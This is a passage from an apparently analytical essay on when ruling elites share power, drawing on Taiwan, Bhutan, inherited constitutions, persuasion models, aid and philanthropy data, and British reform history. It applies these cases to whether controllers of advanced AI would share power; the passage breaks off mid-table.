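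An earlier essay by Slater and Wong (2012) describes four kinds of setback: lost votes in a rigged election, an economic crisis, mass protest, and a foreign patron's threat to withdraw support. Protests are a clearer warning when they unite several social classes and question the party's right to rule. Slater and Wong call the period just after the peak of a party's power the "bittersweet spot".

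A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a party values the next twenty years at 100 if it rules as a dictatorship, 70 if it rules as an elected government that has to tolerate critics and independent courts, and 0 if it loses power.

| Party's position | Chance of keeping power as a dictatorship | Chance of keeping power through fair elections | Value of holding on | Value of conceding |
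|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 95% | 90% | 95 | 63 |
| Just past its peak | 50% | 80% | 50 | 56 |
| Near collapse | 30% | 20% | 30 | 14 |

The party concedes only in the middle row, because it has no need to at its peak and would probably lose the election near collapse.

*Democratization Through Strength* (Democracy Paradox, 2022) quotes the political scientist Michael Miller's related argument that democratisation is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible. If so, the easiest concessions to get are those that change least at first. They can still matter a great deal later, because voters can remove the ruling party once it becomes unpopular.

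### Taiwan, and parties that held on

Taiwan is the clearest case. The Kuomintang (KMT) had ruled the island under martial law since the late 1940s and had overseen rapid growth. In the early 1980s its electoral dominance began to weaken, despite repression and severe gerrymandering. According to a review in Inside Story, civic groups were also calling for reform, Taiwanese nationalists were gaining support and the cold war was ending. The KMT lifted martial law in 1987, under President Chiang Ching-kuo, and later allowed fully contested elections. Its candidate won the first direct presidential election in 1996, and the party held the presidency until 2000.

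The KMT was therefore under pressure, though the cold war ended too late to explain why it lifted martial law. But Taiwan differs from the cases the threat explanation describes, because the party could probably have held on to power by force for some time and had good reason to think it would win without force.

South Korea is a less convincing example. In April 1987 its military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, defended the existing constitution and then chose a general, Roh Tae-woo, to succeed him. Public uproar led to a more open election, which Roh won. The government seems to have given way because of protest, though the ruling party's strength helps explain why it stayed in office.

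Malaysia's ruling party, UMNO, did not concede. Slater and Wong argue that it reached its bittersweet spot in 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, but that the warning was ambiguous and the prime minister unusually ready to use coercion. UMNO then held national office for another twenty years, until it lost the 2018 election, so it is hard to say that its leaders misjudged their own interests when they refused to open up. Singapore's People's Action Party looked ideally placed to concede after modest losses in 2011, but it kept the system that favours it and has won every election since.

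Slater and Wong's later book, *From Development to Democracy* (2022), covers twelve Asian cases, of which six experimented with democracy. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan became stable democracies, while Indonesia, Myanmar and Thailand had incomplete or interrupted ones. Slater and Wong argue that rulers need to be confident both that they will win and that the country will remain stable. In a 2023 review, Croissant asks how anyone can know that Singapore's rulers lack confidence in stability. This is a weakness in the theory, because whenever a strong party refuses to concede, the refusal can be taken as evidence that it was not confident enough.

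People can also mistake an accidental transition to democracy for one that rulers planned. *Democracy by Mistake* finds that democracy has spread most often because rulers who were trying to prevent it made errors that weakened their hold on power.

### Bhutan's king

Bhutan, a small Himalayan kingdom, is the closest case to a secure ruler giving up power. The main steps below come from Penjore's *Causes and Conditions of Bhutan's Democratic Transition*.

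| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1981 | District committees begin to plan local development |
| 1991 | Groups of villages get their own planning committees |
| 1998 | The National Assembly elects the ministers, who take over executive power from the king, and it can again hold a vote of no confidence in him |
| 2001 | The king orders the drafting of a written constitution |
| 2003 | All adults can vote for local leaders |
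| 2006 | The king abdicates in favour of his son |
| 2008 | Voters elect a parliament |

The king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, said monarchy's great weakness was that people became king by birth rather than merit. He also thought a country's security should not depend on one person. He chose to act while Bhutan was peaceful, its economy was growing and its relations with India were good. According to *Constitution-Making in Bhutan*, he went ahead despite "palpable opposition from his people".

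No popular movement was close to overthrowing him, but he faced some pressures. Penjore, who works at a Bhutanese research centre and admires the king, lists protecting the country's sovereignty among the reasons for reform. India had absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975. Bhutan also had a serious internal conflict. Kaul's memo on the monarchy describes policies that replaced Nepali with the national language in schools and promoted a traditional code of etiquette. By the mid-1990s, about 100,000 Nepali speakers from Bhutan were living in refugee camps in Nepal. openDemocracy's *Bhutan's unique democracy* reports that the king's critics saw the reform as a way to silence dissent and secure the monarchy.

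Hausmann (2006) notes in *Democratization from above* that the draft constitution let the monarchy keep "some important powers". The king still commands the armed forces and appoints five of the 25 members of the upper house. But parliament can force a king to abdicate if three-quarters of its members agree and voters confirm the decision in a referendum. Kings must also now retire at 65, according to *Some Impact of Democratic Politics in Bhutan*, though Jigme Singye Wangchuck had left the throne at 51.

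Gaining acceptance cannot have been the Bhutanese king's main reason, because he already had it. *Beyond the Ballot Box* says that he wanted the constitution's legitimacy to come from the people, but they regarded it as his gift. In the 2008 election, according to The Globalist's *Bhutan, the World's Youngest Democracy*, most voters chose politicians who had served under the king. A better explanation is that he was thinking about his successors. A king with limited powers can do less damage if he is incompetent, so the public has less reason to abolish the throne. The king may also have thought reform was right.

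### Constitutions that protect departing elites

Rulers who give up power often write the rules for their successors. Albertus and Menaldo (2018), in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, count 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66 percent), the new democracy inherited a constitution from the dictatorship. After 1950, the share was 70 percent.

These constitutions can protect the old elite by giving its supporters extra seats, banning hostile parties or shielding former officials from prosecution. Many also require a very large majority for any amendment, so that a newly elected government cannot easily remove these protections.

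In Myanmar, the army wrote a constitution that gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block amendments. The opposition won the 2015 election by a landslide, but the constitution barred its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency, so her party created a new office for her. Because the army had kept its weapons as well as its veto, the elected government could last only as long as the generals tolerated it, and the army seized power again in 2021.

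Such protections seem to work for the people who write them. Albertus and Menaldo estimate that a democracy with an inherited constitution is 25 percent less likely to punish its last dictator with exile, prison or death. Of the 80 inherited constitutions, 26 were later annulled. Major reforms usually came after the most powerful members of the old regime had died. Sweden kept its inherited constitution until 1974.

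A ruler who would otherwise hold on may concede if the terms are safe. In the earlier example, suppose the constitution lets the party's leaders keep their property and freedom if they lose an election, so that losing is worth 30 to the party. Conceding near collapse is then worth 14 + 0.8 × 30 = 38, more than the 30 the party expects from holding on. The public gets an election it would not otherwise have had, but may have to live with the old elite's privileges for decades.

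An elite may draft a protective constitution because it expects to lose power soon, so the high percentages do not show that most of these rulers were secure. The count can also miss a ruler's influence. For example, Albertus and Menaldo do not include Bhutan among the 80, although its king commissioned the constitution years before the first parliamentary election.

AI controllers could keep some powers for themselves in similar ways. A company might let an outside body block the release of new models but exempt its military contracts, or keep a veto over any change to the body's rules. A time limit on such privileges would make them much less harmful to everyone else.

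### Whose acceptance an AI controller needs

An AI controller needs only the people who can withhold important things it needs to accept its authority, and AI may reduce several of those needs.

| Group | What the controller needs from it | As AI does more of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Skilled work and obedience | The need shrinks most, since AI can replace staff who refuse |
| Investors | Money for chips and data centres | It shrinks once profits can pay for growth |
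| Users | Income and political goodwill | It shrinks if the controller can earn more by using its AI than by selling access |
| Governments | Legal permission and protection | It remains for companies while states have more force |
| Foreign states | Supplies, markets and military restraint | Needs for supplies and markets may shrink, but restraint matters while rivals are armed |

A government that controls AI relies on officials and soldiers much as a company relies on employees. If AI could do their jobs, the government would have much less need to be seen as legitimate at home.

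A company will therefore probably need acceptance from governments and foreign states for longer than from any other group. If it shared power to win their acceptance, it might give them board seats and give the general public no power. It might also win acceptance without sharing power, by making people richer, as the KMT did for decades.

An AI company cannot win an election, but it could do something comparable by submitting to an outside body that it expects will usually agree with it. Suppose an elected assembly had the final say over new models, and the company expected it to approve nine out of ten. The company would lose little and might gain a great deal of trust. This would still be power-sharing if the company really had to accept the assembly's rejection of the tenth.

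The example of the ruling party also suggests when a controller would refuse to share power. At the party's peak, even certain victory in fair elections would be worth only 70, compared with 95 for holding on. If AI-based surveillance and policing kept a government's chance of survival at 95 percent indefinitely, it would never reach the bittersweet spot. AI could also make a party more willing to share power by producing growth that made it more confident of winning. Slater and Wong think China's Communist Party might be more likely to concede after growing stronger than in a crisis. But without competitive elections, the party has trouble judging how it would do in a fair one.

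Bhutan suggests that rulers may share power because they worry about their successors, even when their own power is not in decline. A founder of an AI company who trusts their own judgement may likewise worry about who will control the company later. Giving an outside body binding powers would limit a bad successor, though it would also limit the founder. This motive is weaker for controllers who think they can choose their successors well, or who expect an AI system to carry out their wishes after they are gone.

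### Whether persuasion could replace sharing

A controller might find it easier to change people's minds than to give them a say. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs the support of at least half the public for each decision but can pay to shift opinion. The elite's preference between two possible policies changes with circumstances.

The cost of persuading the public rises faster than the share persuaded. One version sets the cost at *kx*², where *x* is the share of the public the elite persuades and *k* measures how expensive persuasion is. An elite that considers only the current decision will pay this cost if it is no more than *H*, the value to the elite of getting its way.

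Suppose *H* is 1 and *k* is 25. The elite can then afford to change the minds of at most 20 percent of the public, so it needs 30 percent already on its side to reach a majority. If AI reduces *k* to 1, the elite can start with no support and still win a majority at a cost of 0.25. The public could then no longer stop any decision, even though every decision would have majority approval.

The elite in this model never pays for more support than it needs. Because it may want the opposite policy next time, it also prefers an evenly split public, which is easy to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite moves opinion towards an even split whenever it intervenes, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

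The model does not include sharing power as an option for the elite, so it cannot be used to predict whether they would choose sharing or persuasion. But when persuasion is easy, the elite have less reason to share power to win approval. A controller who can persuade easily might even be more willing to hold public votes, knowing how to win them.

However, a policy can have public approval without the elite being seen as legitimate. When the public is evenly split, half of it opposes each decision and may not accept the elite's right to make it. The model also assumes that the elite can always persuade people if it spends enough. People who discovered that a controller was manipulating them might stop trusting it altogether, and investors or foreign governments could use their own AI to check its claims.

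Rivals would make it harder for any one controller to secure lasting support. In a second version of the model, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. When persuasion is expensive, one of them may push opinion so far that the other will not pay to reverse it. In the example with *k* at 25, that means moving support for a policy to at least 70 percent or at most 30 percent. When persuasion is cheap, neither elite can hold the public's support for long. Each gets its way whenever it is in office, so the public still does not decide.

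A controller that used persuasion to manufacture support would also find it harder to tell when its real support was falling. The KMT could see its vote slipping while it was still strong enough to win fair elections. A controller with manufactured majorities might discover its unpopularity only when the persuasion failed, when it would have much less to gain from a fair vote.

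## The view that secure controllers would share out of goodwill

In the explanations so far, an elite that shares power gets safety, better government, allies or acceptance in return. Someone whose AI was far stronger than anyone else's might need none of these. According to the goodwill view, such a person would treat others well anyway, because most people have some kindness in them and being kind would require giving up almost nothing.

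### The argument and its premises

The richer people are, the less they sacrifice by giving away a given amount. Suppose one person controlled an economy that produced $100 trillion a year, a little less than the world produces now, and spent 1 percent of it on everyone else. Eight billion people would get $125 each. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, the same 1 percent would give them $125,000 each. When the investor Warren Buffett promised more than 99 percent of his fortune to charity, he wrote that he and his family would "give up nothing we need or want" (*My Philanthropic Pledge*, 2010).

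Defenders of this view assume that most people wish others more good than harm. They point out that even powerful people usually care for children and pets and give something to charity. Sceptics reply that those who win power are not typical, because ruthlessness often helps them win it. Defenders partly accept this but add that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy. Both sides agree that a ruler who enjoyed cruelty would be a disaster, since nobody could remove them.

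Defenders also think that rulers do most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. A king who expected his rivals to kill his family had reason to strike first. Russian landlords exploited their serfs mostly for money rather than pleasure. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries, then had so many animals slaughtered to meet this target that production collapsed. A ruler with a loyal AI far more capable than any human would have no rivals to fear, no need for anyone's labour and much better information. On this view, power seems to corrupt because rulers have always had to fight to keep it.

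Sceptics respond by citing King Leopold II, who reigned in Belgium under a constitution while he owned the Congo outright. His agents in the Congo used forced labour to collect rubber, and enormous numbers of people died. His temperament cannot explain why he treated the two peoples so differently, so sceptics point to the fact that only the Belgians could restrain him. Defenders can reply that he exploited the Congolese because he wanted rubber, and that a ruler with enough AI would not need to exploit anyone. But the United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and still drove them off their land. An AI controller might also want land or energy that other people were using.

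The argument weakens if several controllers compete, because each would have reason to spend its resources on staying ahead, and the least generous might win. Defenders respond that intense competition would probably be brief, and that even a small share of a fast-growing economy would make people richer than they have ever been. Still, the case for goodwill is strongest when one person or a small, friendly group has no rivals.

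Finally, defenders expect a secure ruler to improve over time. The ruler could think for centuries, listen to critics without fearing them and ask an honest AI whether they were right. Sceptics doubt that many rulers would want an honest adviser when they could order the AI to flatter them. Comfort may also remove the pressure to change. A three-year-old whose AI granted every wish, for example, might not grow into a wise adult. Even people who are physically safe worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape a whole culture to win admiration.

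### Why giving money is easier than giving up control

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports benefit-sharing much better than power-sharing, because great wealth makes each extra dollar matter less to its owner but does not make the final say over decisions matter less. A ruler who gives away 1 percent of a vast income still has almost all of it, but one who lets an elected assembly decide whether to release a new AI system may lose that decision completely, however rich they are.

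The view's premises even give a kind ruler reasons to keep control. If security makes people kind, a ruler whom others can remove could become less kind. Defenders also expect rulers to avoid fixing their early values permanently, because people with secure power seldom want to limit their own freedom. A binding promise to share power would also limit that freedom. Some defenders conclude that letting a few people control the strongest AI would be safer than giving everyone a system capable of taking over the world, though they would prefer those few to answer to the public.

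People who depend on a ruler's goodwill are also exposed to the ruler's mistakes and neglect. India suffered repeated famines under British rule and has had none on the same scale since independence. Indians had no way to vote out British officials who failed to act, so famines could happen even if no official wanted people to starve.

### Whether changed values widened the vote

The historical version of the goodwill view is that elites extended the vote because they came to think it unfair to exclude most people. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Enlightenment view, after the eighteenth-century movement whose writers argued for natural rights and government by consent.

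Acemoglu and Robinson's main objection concerns timing. The ideas of Rousseau and Thomas Paine had spread widely in Europe by the early nineteenth century, so it is hard to see why they would have persuaded the elites of Britain and France decades before those of Germany and Sweden. Acemoglu and Robinson find that the dates of reform match industrialisation, inequality and unrest much better. Sweden's Conservatives gave way on male suffrage too quickly for a change of moral outlook to explain it.

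The objection is weaker against the idea that values played a supporting part. Landowners could have read Paine and been unmoved, while their grandchildren grew up taking some of his ideas for granted. Values may also affect how a frightened elite responds, since an elite that is ashamed to fire on crowds has fewer alternatives to reform. But in that case values add to the effect of pressure, which a secure AI controller would not face.

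Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for British women, whose enfranchisement they attribute mostly to changed attitudes. Giving women the vote was unlikely to move much money from rich to poor, so the elite had less to lose by acting on its values. Campaigners had bombed railway stations and a house belonging to the politician David Lloyd George, but they could not have started a revolution. Their leader Emmeline Pankhurst nevertheless believed that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised". Another possible explanation is party competition, which Teele found important in many countries. If values did matter most, the case suggests that an elite is most likely to share power out of conscience when it has little to lose by doing so.

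### What rich countries give

Foreign aid is a useful test of goodwill because its recipients cannot vote in donor countries, and most have little other leverage over them. The main donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. This was 0.26 percent of their combined national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024. After adjusting for inflation, aid fell by 23.1 percent, the largest annual drop on record, and American aid fell by 56.9 percent. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income.

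In June, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecast that aid would fall by a further 6.9 percent in 2026, to 0.23 percent of national income. This forecast uses a slightly different measure, which puts the 2025 figure at 0.25 percent. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa was expected to fall by 11.6 percent, after falling by 26.3 percent in 2025. Aid would have risen by 1.4 percent if donors had kept it at the same share of income, so a shortage of money does not fully explain the cuts.

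Supporters of the goodwill view could attribute the recent fall in aid to insecurity. The OECD lists geopolitical tension and pressure for more defence spending among the causes, and SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) makes the same connection. Governments that feel threatened do seem to be giving less. But the only other time on record that aid fell for three years running was 1992–95, just after the Cold War, when rich countries had lost their most dangerous rival. If security made donors generous, aid should have risen then. It likely fell because some earlier aid had been a way of keeping allies.

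Aid still follows the donors' interests. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid in 2025, including money from European Union institutions. This was the most any country has ever received in a year, and more than the main donors gave directly to all the world's least developed countries together. Many donors no doubt sympathise with Ukrainians, but they also see Ukraine's defence as part of their own.

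Low rates of giving do not by themselves refute the argument. If the world economy were a thousand times larger than $100 trillion, 0.26 percent of it would still be $32,500 a year for each of eight billion people. The sudden cuts are more worrying, because the recipients could do nothing to stop them. Donor governments also differ from a single AI ruler because they answer to taxpayers, many of whom are not rich, and no ordinary taxpayer can expect to solve poverty alone.

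### What billionaires give

Billionaires are closer to the AI case, since they already have far more money than they can spend on comfort. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year. They own around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They therefore give about 6 percent of that income, an amount they could give without getting poorer. Forethought also finds little sign that richer people give a larger share.

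Individual giving varies widely around these averages. According to Fortune (2026), George Soros has given away 76 percent of his net worth and Buffett 30 percent. John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*, reports that MacKenzie Scott had given about 40 percent by 2025, while Bezos, her former husband, had given about 1.7 percent. Bezos's gifts in 2026 came to less than 0.2 percent of his fortune of about $377 billion. Scott's fortune also came from Amazon, so wealth alone evidently does not determine generosity. If one person controlled advanced AI and ruled alone, people could not rely on average generosity, and a great deal would depend on how generous that person was.

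The Giving Pledge is a test of whether rich people do what they say they will. Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched it in 2010, and signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) followed the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. The 32 who were still billionaires had become 283 percent richer, or 166 percent after inflation. Laura and John Arnold were the only living first-year couple who had given away half their wealth. Of the 22 American signatories from any year who had died, eight had met the pledge, although some estates were still unsettled.

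The living signatories have not broken their promise, since they can still keep it in their wills. Collins and colleagues also judge the pledge harshly, and they work for an institute that campaigns for stricter rules on charity. But their figures show that wealth can grow faster than sincere donors give it away. AI controllers whose fortunes grew much faster would find it even easier to put off giving, and if they expected to live for centuries, they might never reach the point when their wills would take effect.

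The first signatories gave an estimated $206 billion, but 80 percent of it went to private foundations, which let donors and their families keep deciding who receives money they no longer own. An AI founder could similarly pledge nearly all their shares to charity while keeping the votes that control the company.

Elon Musk's latest promise would also leave control of SpaceX largely unchanged. John reports that SpaceX plans to issue a share to each child with an active government-backed savings account, and that Musk has promised to match it with one of his own in June 2027. Two shares each would give the children very little say in how the company is run. The shares are together worth nearly $18 billion, so Musk's half would cost him about 1 percent of his $884 billion fortune. Musk had not transferred any of his shares by the start of December 2026.

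### What people give in experiments

Economists use the dictator game to study how much people share when the recipient has no leverage over them. One person receives some money, often about $10, and decides how much to give a stranger, who must accept the decision. In a 2011 review of more than a hundred such experiments, Christoph Engel found that people gave 28 percent of the money on average. About 36 percent gave nothing, and 17 percent split the money equally.

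In the related ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. A 2004 review by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues put the average offer at 40 percent. The comparison between the two averages is rough because the participants and countries differed, but it suggests that people give noticeably more when the other side can punish them, and that much of the giving does not depend on punishment.

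People give less when they feel they own the money and nobody is watching. Todd Cherry and colleagues reported in 2002 that when American students had earned their money in a test and the experimenters could not tell who gave what, about 95 percent gave nothing. Founders of AI companies may well feel they have earned their wealth, though the public would be watching them. The games also involve small sums and a single choice, and keeping $10 from a stranger does not show that a person with billions would let that stranger go hungry. Players also cannot hand over the right to make the next decision, so the games provide little direct evidence about sharing power.

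Human treatment of farm animals is a less encouraging comparison. People have secure power over chickens, which cannot organise or complain. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. People got much richer in that period and could more easily afford to treat animals well. Defenders of the goodwill view can answer that most people care far less about chickens than about other humans, and that cheap meat still saves them money. But people who control advanced AI might also come to see ordinary people as less important, or care more about new kinds of minds than about people already alive.

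### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

In the most hopeful version of the goodwill view, anyone who thought long enough, with good advice, would discover what is truly best and want to bring it about. If so, even a world dictator might produce an excellent future. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of its draft essay believed this.

There is some reason to think secure controllers would share out of goodwill. Many moral disagreements are disagreements about facts, which a superintelligent adviser could help settle. Rich people also run out of personal needs, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually direct most of their spending. But Forethought points out that some selfish wishes have no limit. A ruler might want ever more galaxies or copies of themselves, and so might never fund the moral public goods that many other people want.

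Forethought also doubts that today's agreement about values would last. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, partly because these help with almost any other goal. Once everyone has them, people will have to decide what they want them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might fill the universe with minds in constant bliss, which might seem a terrible waste to someone who values achievement. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, and people's values may move much further apart as they do more.

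Rulers may also not want to adopt the views they would reach through reflection. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are wrong. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after thousands of years of reflection you would decide a stranger needed the money more, but you would probably still buy the present.

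The essay's central argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, they may be strange and demanding, and people who learned them might not act on them. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of minds should have them.

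Forethought asks whether humanity would achieve most of the value it could, a very demanding standard. A ruler could fall far short of it and still make sure that everyone had food, medicine and a comfortable home. The values people already share may be enough for that. They offer much less protection to those whose interests people now dispute or ignore, such as digital minds designed never to complain.

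Forethought thinks trade is a more likely route to a very good future than everyone reaching the same values. A small minority with good values could bargain with people who wanted different things, as long as it had some resources. If one person in a thousand would come to hold those values after reflection, a group of a million would probably include about a thousand such people, but a group of ten would have only about a 1 percent chance of including any. Forethought therefore counts concentrated power as an obstacle. It also warns that bargaining could go badly if some groups used threats.

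A ruler who wants to do good, and accepts that their own values may be badly wrong, has a reason to share power out of goodwill alone, because they should want other people to be able to correct them. Bhutan's king may have thought in a similar way when he argued that a country's safety should not depend on one person. But this motive requires self-doubt as well as kindness, and Forethought observes that people seldom act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality. People who have just won a race to control advanced AI may be even less inclined to doubt themselves.

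## What the historical tests say about fear and gain

A politician's speech or the date of a riot can fit several explanations, as the arguments over Earl Grey and Disraeli show. Economists and political scientists have therefore looked for patterns across many countries, towns and MPs. Most of their tests concern fear, because riots and revolutions are easier to count than an elite's hopes for better government.

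### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

If elites share power out of fear, reform should follow unrest. According to *Democracy by Mistake*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski examined 348 extensions of the vote and found this pattern. But an economic slump or an unpopular government can cause both riots and reform, so reform may follow unrest even if nobody in power is afraid.

Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoided this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. An uprising in Paris could alarm the government in Copenhagen, but Danish politics had not caused it. They recorded revolutionary events across Europe from 1820 to 1938 and measured how close each one was to other countries, in distance and in language.

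In their version of the threat model, the elite cannot tell whether a revolution is coming, so it learns from its neighbours. It extends the vote when news pushes its estimate of the current danger above

*q*<sub>c</sub> = 1 − (*D*/*E*) × [1 − β(1 − *q*)] / (1 − β)

where *q* is its usual estimate of the chance of revolution, *E* and *D* are a rich person's incomes under elite rule and in a democracy, and β is again the weight on next period's income. With the incomes from the earlier example (16 and 13.6) and β at 0.9, an elite that usually puts the danger at 1 percent would extend the vote once it thought the danger had reached about 7 percent. If its usual estimate were above 1.7 percent, it would not wait for news.

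Aidt and Jensen ran two tests of this, one on the share of potential voters who had the vote and one on how likely a country was to pass a reform. Both tests allowed for other possible causes, including income, education, the growth of cities, trade and war. Nearby revolutions made reform more likely in both. War also seemed to help, but they found little sign that countries extended the vote because they had become richer or better educated.

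These results favour fear as the explanation, but a revolution abroad may also give radicals an example to follow or persuade some of the elite that reform is right. Aidt and Jensen try to allow for countries learning from one another, but it is hard to tell whether a government reformed out of fear or because it was persuaded. The test also cannot show why elites gave people the vote instead of money.

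### The Swing riots and the 1831 election

A test within one country avoids comparing places as different as Denmark and France. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) studies the British election of spring 1831, which was in effect a referendum on the reform bill. The Whigs supported the bill and nearly all the Tories opposed it. The Swing riots had peaked the previous November, between the previous general election and this one. Most boroughs with MPs were market towns surrounded by farmland, so some voters had seen the riots firsthand while others had only read about them.

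Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then compared the Whigs' results in constituencies with more and fewer riots nearby, allowing for earlier Whig support, the local economy and the power of patrons (landowners and others who could choose a borough's MPs). Across all constituencies, the average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

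| Method | Comparison | Effect on the Whig share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Each extra riot nearby | 0.47 points |
| Matching | Similar constituencies with more than one riot, and with one or none | About 14 points |
| Distance from the first riots | Each extra riot that distance predicts | 2.53 points |

The last method uses travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began. The riots spread along the main roads, so travel time helps predict how many a place had. It should be connected to how people there voted in 1831 only through the riots.

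The three estimates of the riots' effect differ greatly. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby. By the regression estimate, those riots added about 4.5 points to the Whig share, a third of the increase. By the distance estimate, they added 24 points, so without them the Whig share would have fallen to about 33 percent, which seems too low for a party that had just taken office with a popular cause. Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots, but this depends on the larger estimates. By the regression estimate, the Whigs would still have won about 52 percent of English seats without the riots.

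The evidence that the riots had some effect is better. The riots do not predict the results of the 1826, 1830 or 1835 elections, as they would if they had broken out in places that already favoured the Whigs. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference. The effect remains after allowing for local petitions about reform, slavery and the rights of Catholics.

The reason nearby riots changed people's votes is less clear. The rioters wanted higher wages, and the bill did not offer them the vote. Aidt and Franck think voters feared that radicals would recruit the rioters, and hoped a limited reform would satisfy the middle-class people who might lead a revolution. Those voters would have acted from fear, but their aim would have been closer to splitting the opposition than to making the poor a believable promise. Some voters may instead have wanted better policing, as Cox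 and colleagues suggest, or have admired the way the Whig government put the riots down. The Whigs did better in counties where courts had passed harsher sentences, but worse where the government had set up special courts to try rioters.

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, an earlier draft of the study, Aidt and Franck found that the riots mattered most where voters had some independence and had little or no effect where a patron controlled the seat. The riots therefore seem to have swayed ordinary voters more than the great landowners, who had the most power to lose.

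The election was also only one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and the riots cannot explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. Aidt and Franck accept that without the riots Parliament would almost certainly have passed a reform eventually, but not in 1832.

### What moved the MPs

The bill had reached the election only because the House of Commons approved it on 22 March 1831, by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), used the votes of 466 English MPs to compare three possible influences. They measured fear by violent unrest in an MP's county, public opinion by petitions and peaceful meetings about reform, and self-interest mainly by whether the bill would create or abolish seats the MP might hope to win.

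Party explains most of the votes. Only 45 English MPs went against their party: 37 Tories who supported the bill and eight Whigs who opposed it. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than violence after allowing for party. The earlier draft found no effect from the Swing riots. The 2019 study also finds no effect from rural violence, but it finds that violence in towns had some influence.

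Self-interest mattered too. MPs who sat for counties, which stood to gain seats, were 27 percentage points more likely than other MPs to support the bill. But after controlling for party, MPs whose boroughs would disappear were no more likely than others to oppose it.

The same riots could have swayed voters without swaying MPs. Most MPs did not live in their constituencies, and the 2019 study measures unrest across whole counties instead of within 10 kilometres. Controlling for party may also hide some of the effect of fear. If the riots made the Whigs as a whole more determined, comparing Whigs with one another would not show it. Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* (2013), suggest that the threat may have persuaded reluctant Whigs, though it did not soften the Tories' opposition.

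Peaceful protest can also be frightening. In May 1830 more than 100,000 people attended a meeting in Warwickshire. An MP could have taken this as a sign of what the public wanted, or as a warning of how many people might march if Parliament refused. Aidt and Franck count such meetings as evidence of public opinion, so they may underestimate how much fear influenced MPs.

They also calculate that the bill would have failed without the violence in towns, without the peaceful agitation or without the MPs' self-interest. With a majority of one, any influence that changed a few votes was necessary, so the calculation shows that all three mattered but not that they mattered equally.

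### Frequent unrest and Russia's local assemblies

Many theories could explain why reform comes at dangerous moments, but Acemoglu and Robinson's model is unusual in predicting less representation where unrest is more frequent. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested that prediction with the Russian local assemblies of 1864, which could raise taxes for local services such as schools and health care. The law set the number of seats for nobles, town property owners and peasants in each district, and the peasants' share ranged from under 30 percent to over 50 percent.

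Dower and colleagues compared these shares with the amount of peasant unrest between 1851 and 1863. Because records of unrest are incomplete, and something else might have influenced both unrest and seats, they also used two older conditions that made unrest more likely, the extent of serfdom and the mixture of religions in a district. Using either one, they found that districts with more unrest gave peasants fewer seats. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model and contradicts most competing models, which predict that better-organised groups will win more.

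Dower and colleagues then tested the model's explanation. If an assembly guarantees peasants a share of future spending, peasants without one have to rely on the threat of unrest, so unrest should help them more. But the link between unrest and the growth of rural schools, the study's measure of peasants' gains, was more negative in districts without assemblies than in districts with them.

The study supports the model's prediction about seats but not its explanation. A simpler explanation is that officials gave fewer seats to peasants they distrusted. The comparison of schools is less reliable than the comparison of seats, because the districts without assemblies were mostly on the edges of the empire, and the state often governed them differently. Dower and colleagues conclude that no existing model fits both results.

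### Whether a wider vote improved town government

The public-goods explanation implies that a larger electorate should bring more spending on things like sewers. Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024), tested this using the accounts of 150 English and Welsh towns from 1867 to 1900. Town councils paid for water, sewers and streets, mostly from local taxes, and could not legally provide schools or welfare. The share of men who could vote in council elections varied widely, partly because of local customs. For example, some towns refused to register tenants whose landlords paid their taxes for them.

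Chapman found that spending on public goods was highest in towns where about half of adult men could vote. Beyond that point, extending the vote reduced spending by up to a quarter of what a typical town spent. National reforms between 1869 and 1878 added poor voters to the electorate in some towns but not others, and spending grew more slowly in the towns that gained them.

Chapman's explanation is that poor people could least afford to give up private spending. Suppose a new sewer requires a 5 percent tax.

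| Voter | Income | Tax | Most the voter would pay for the sewer | Vote |
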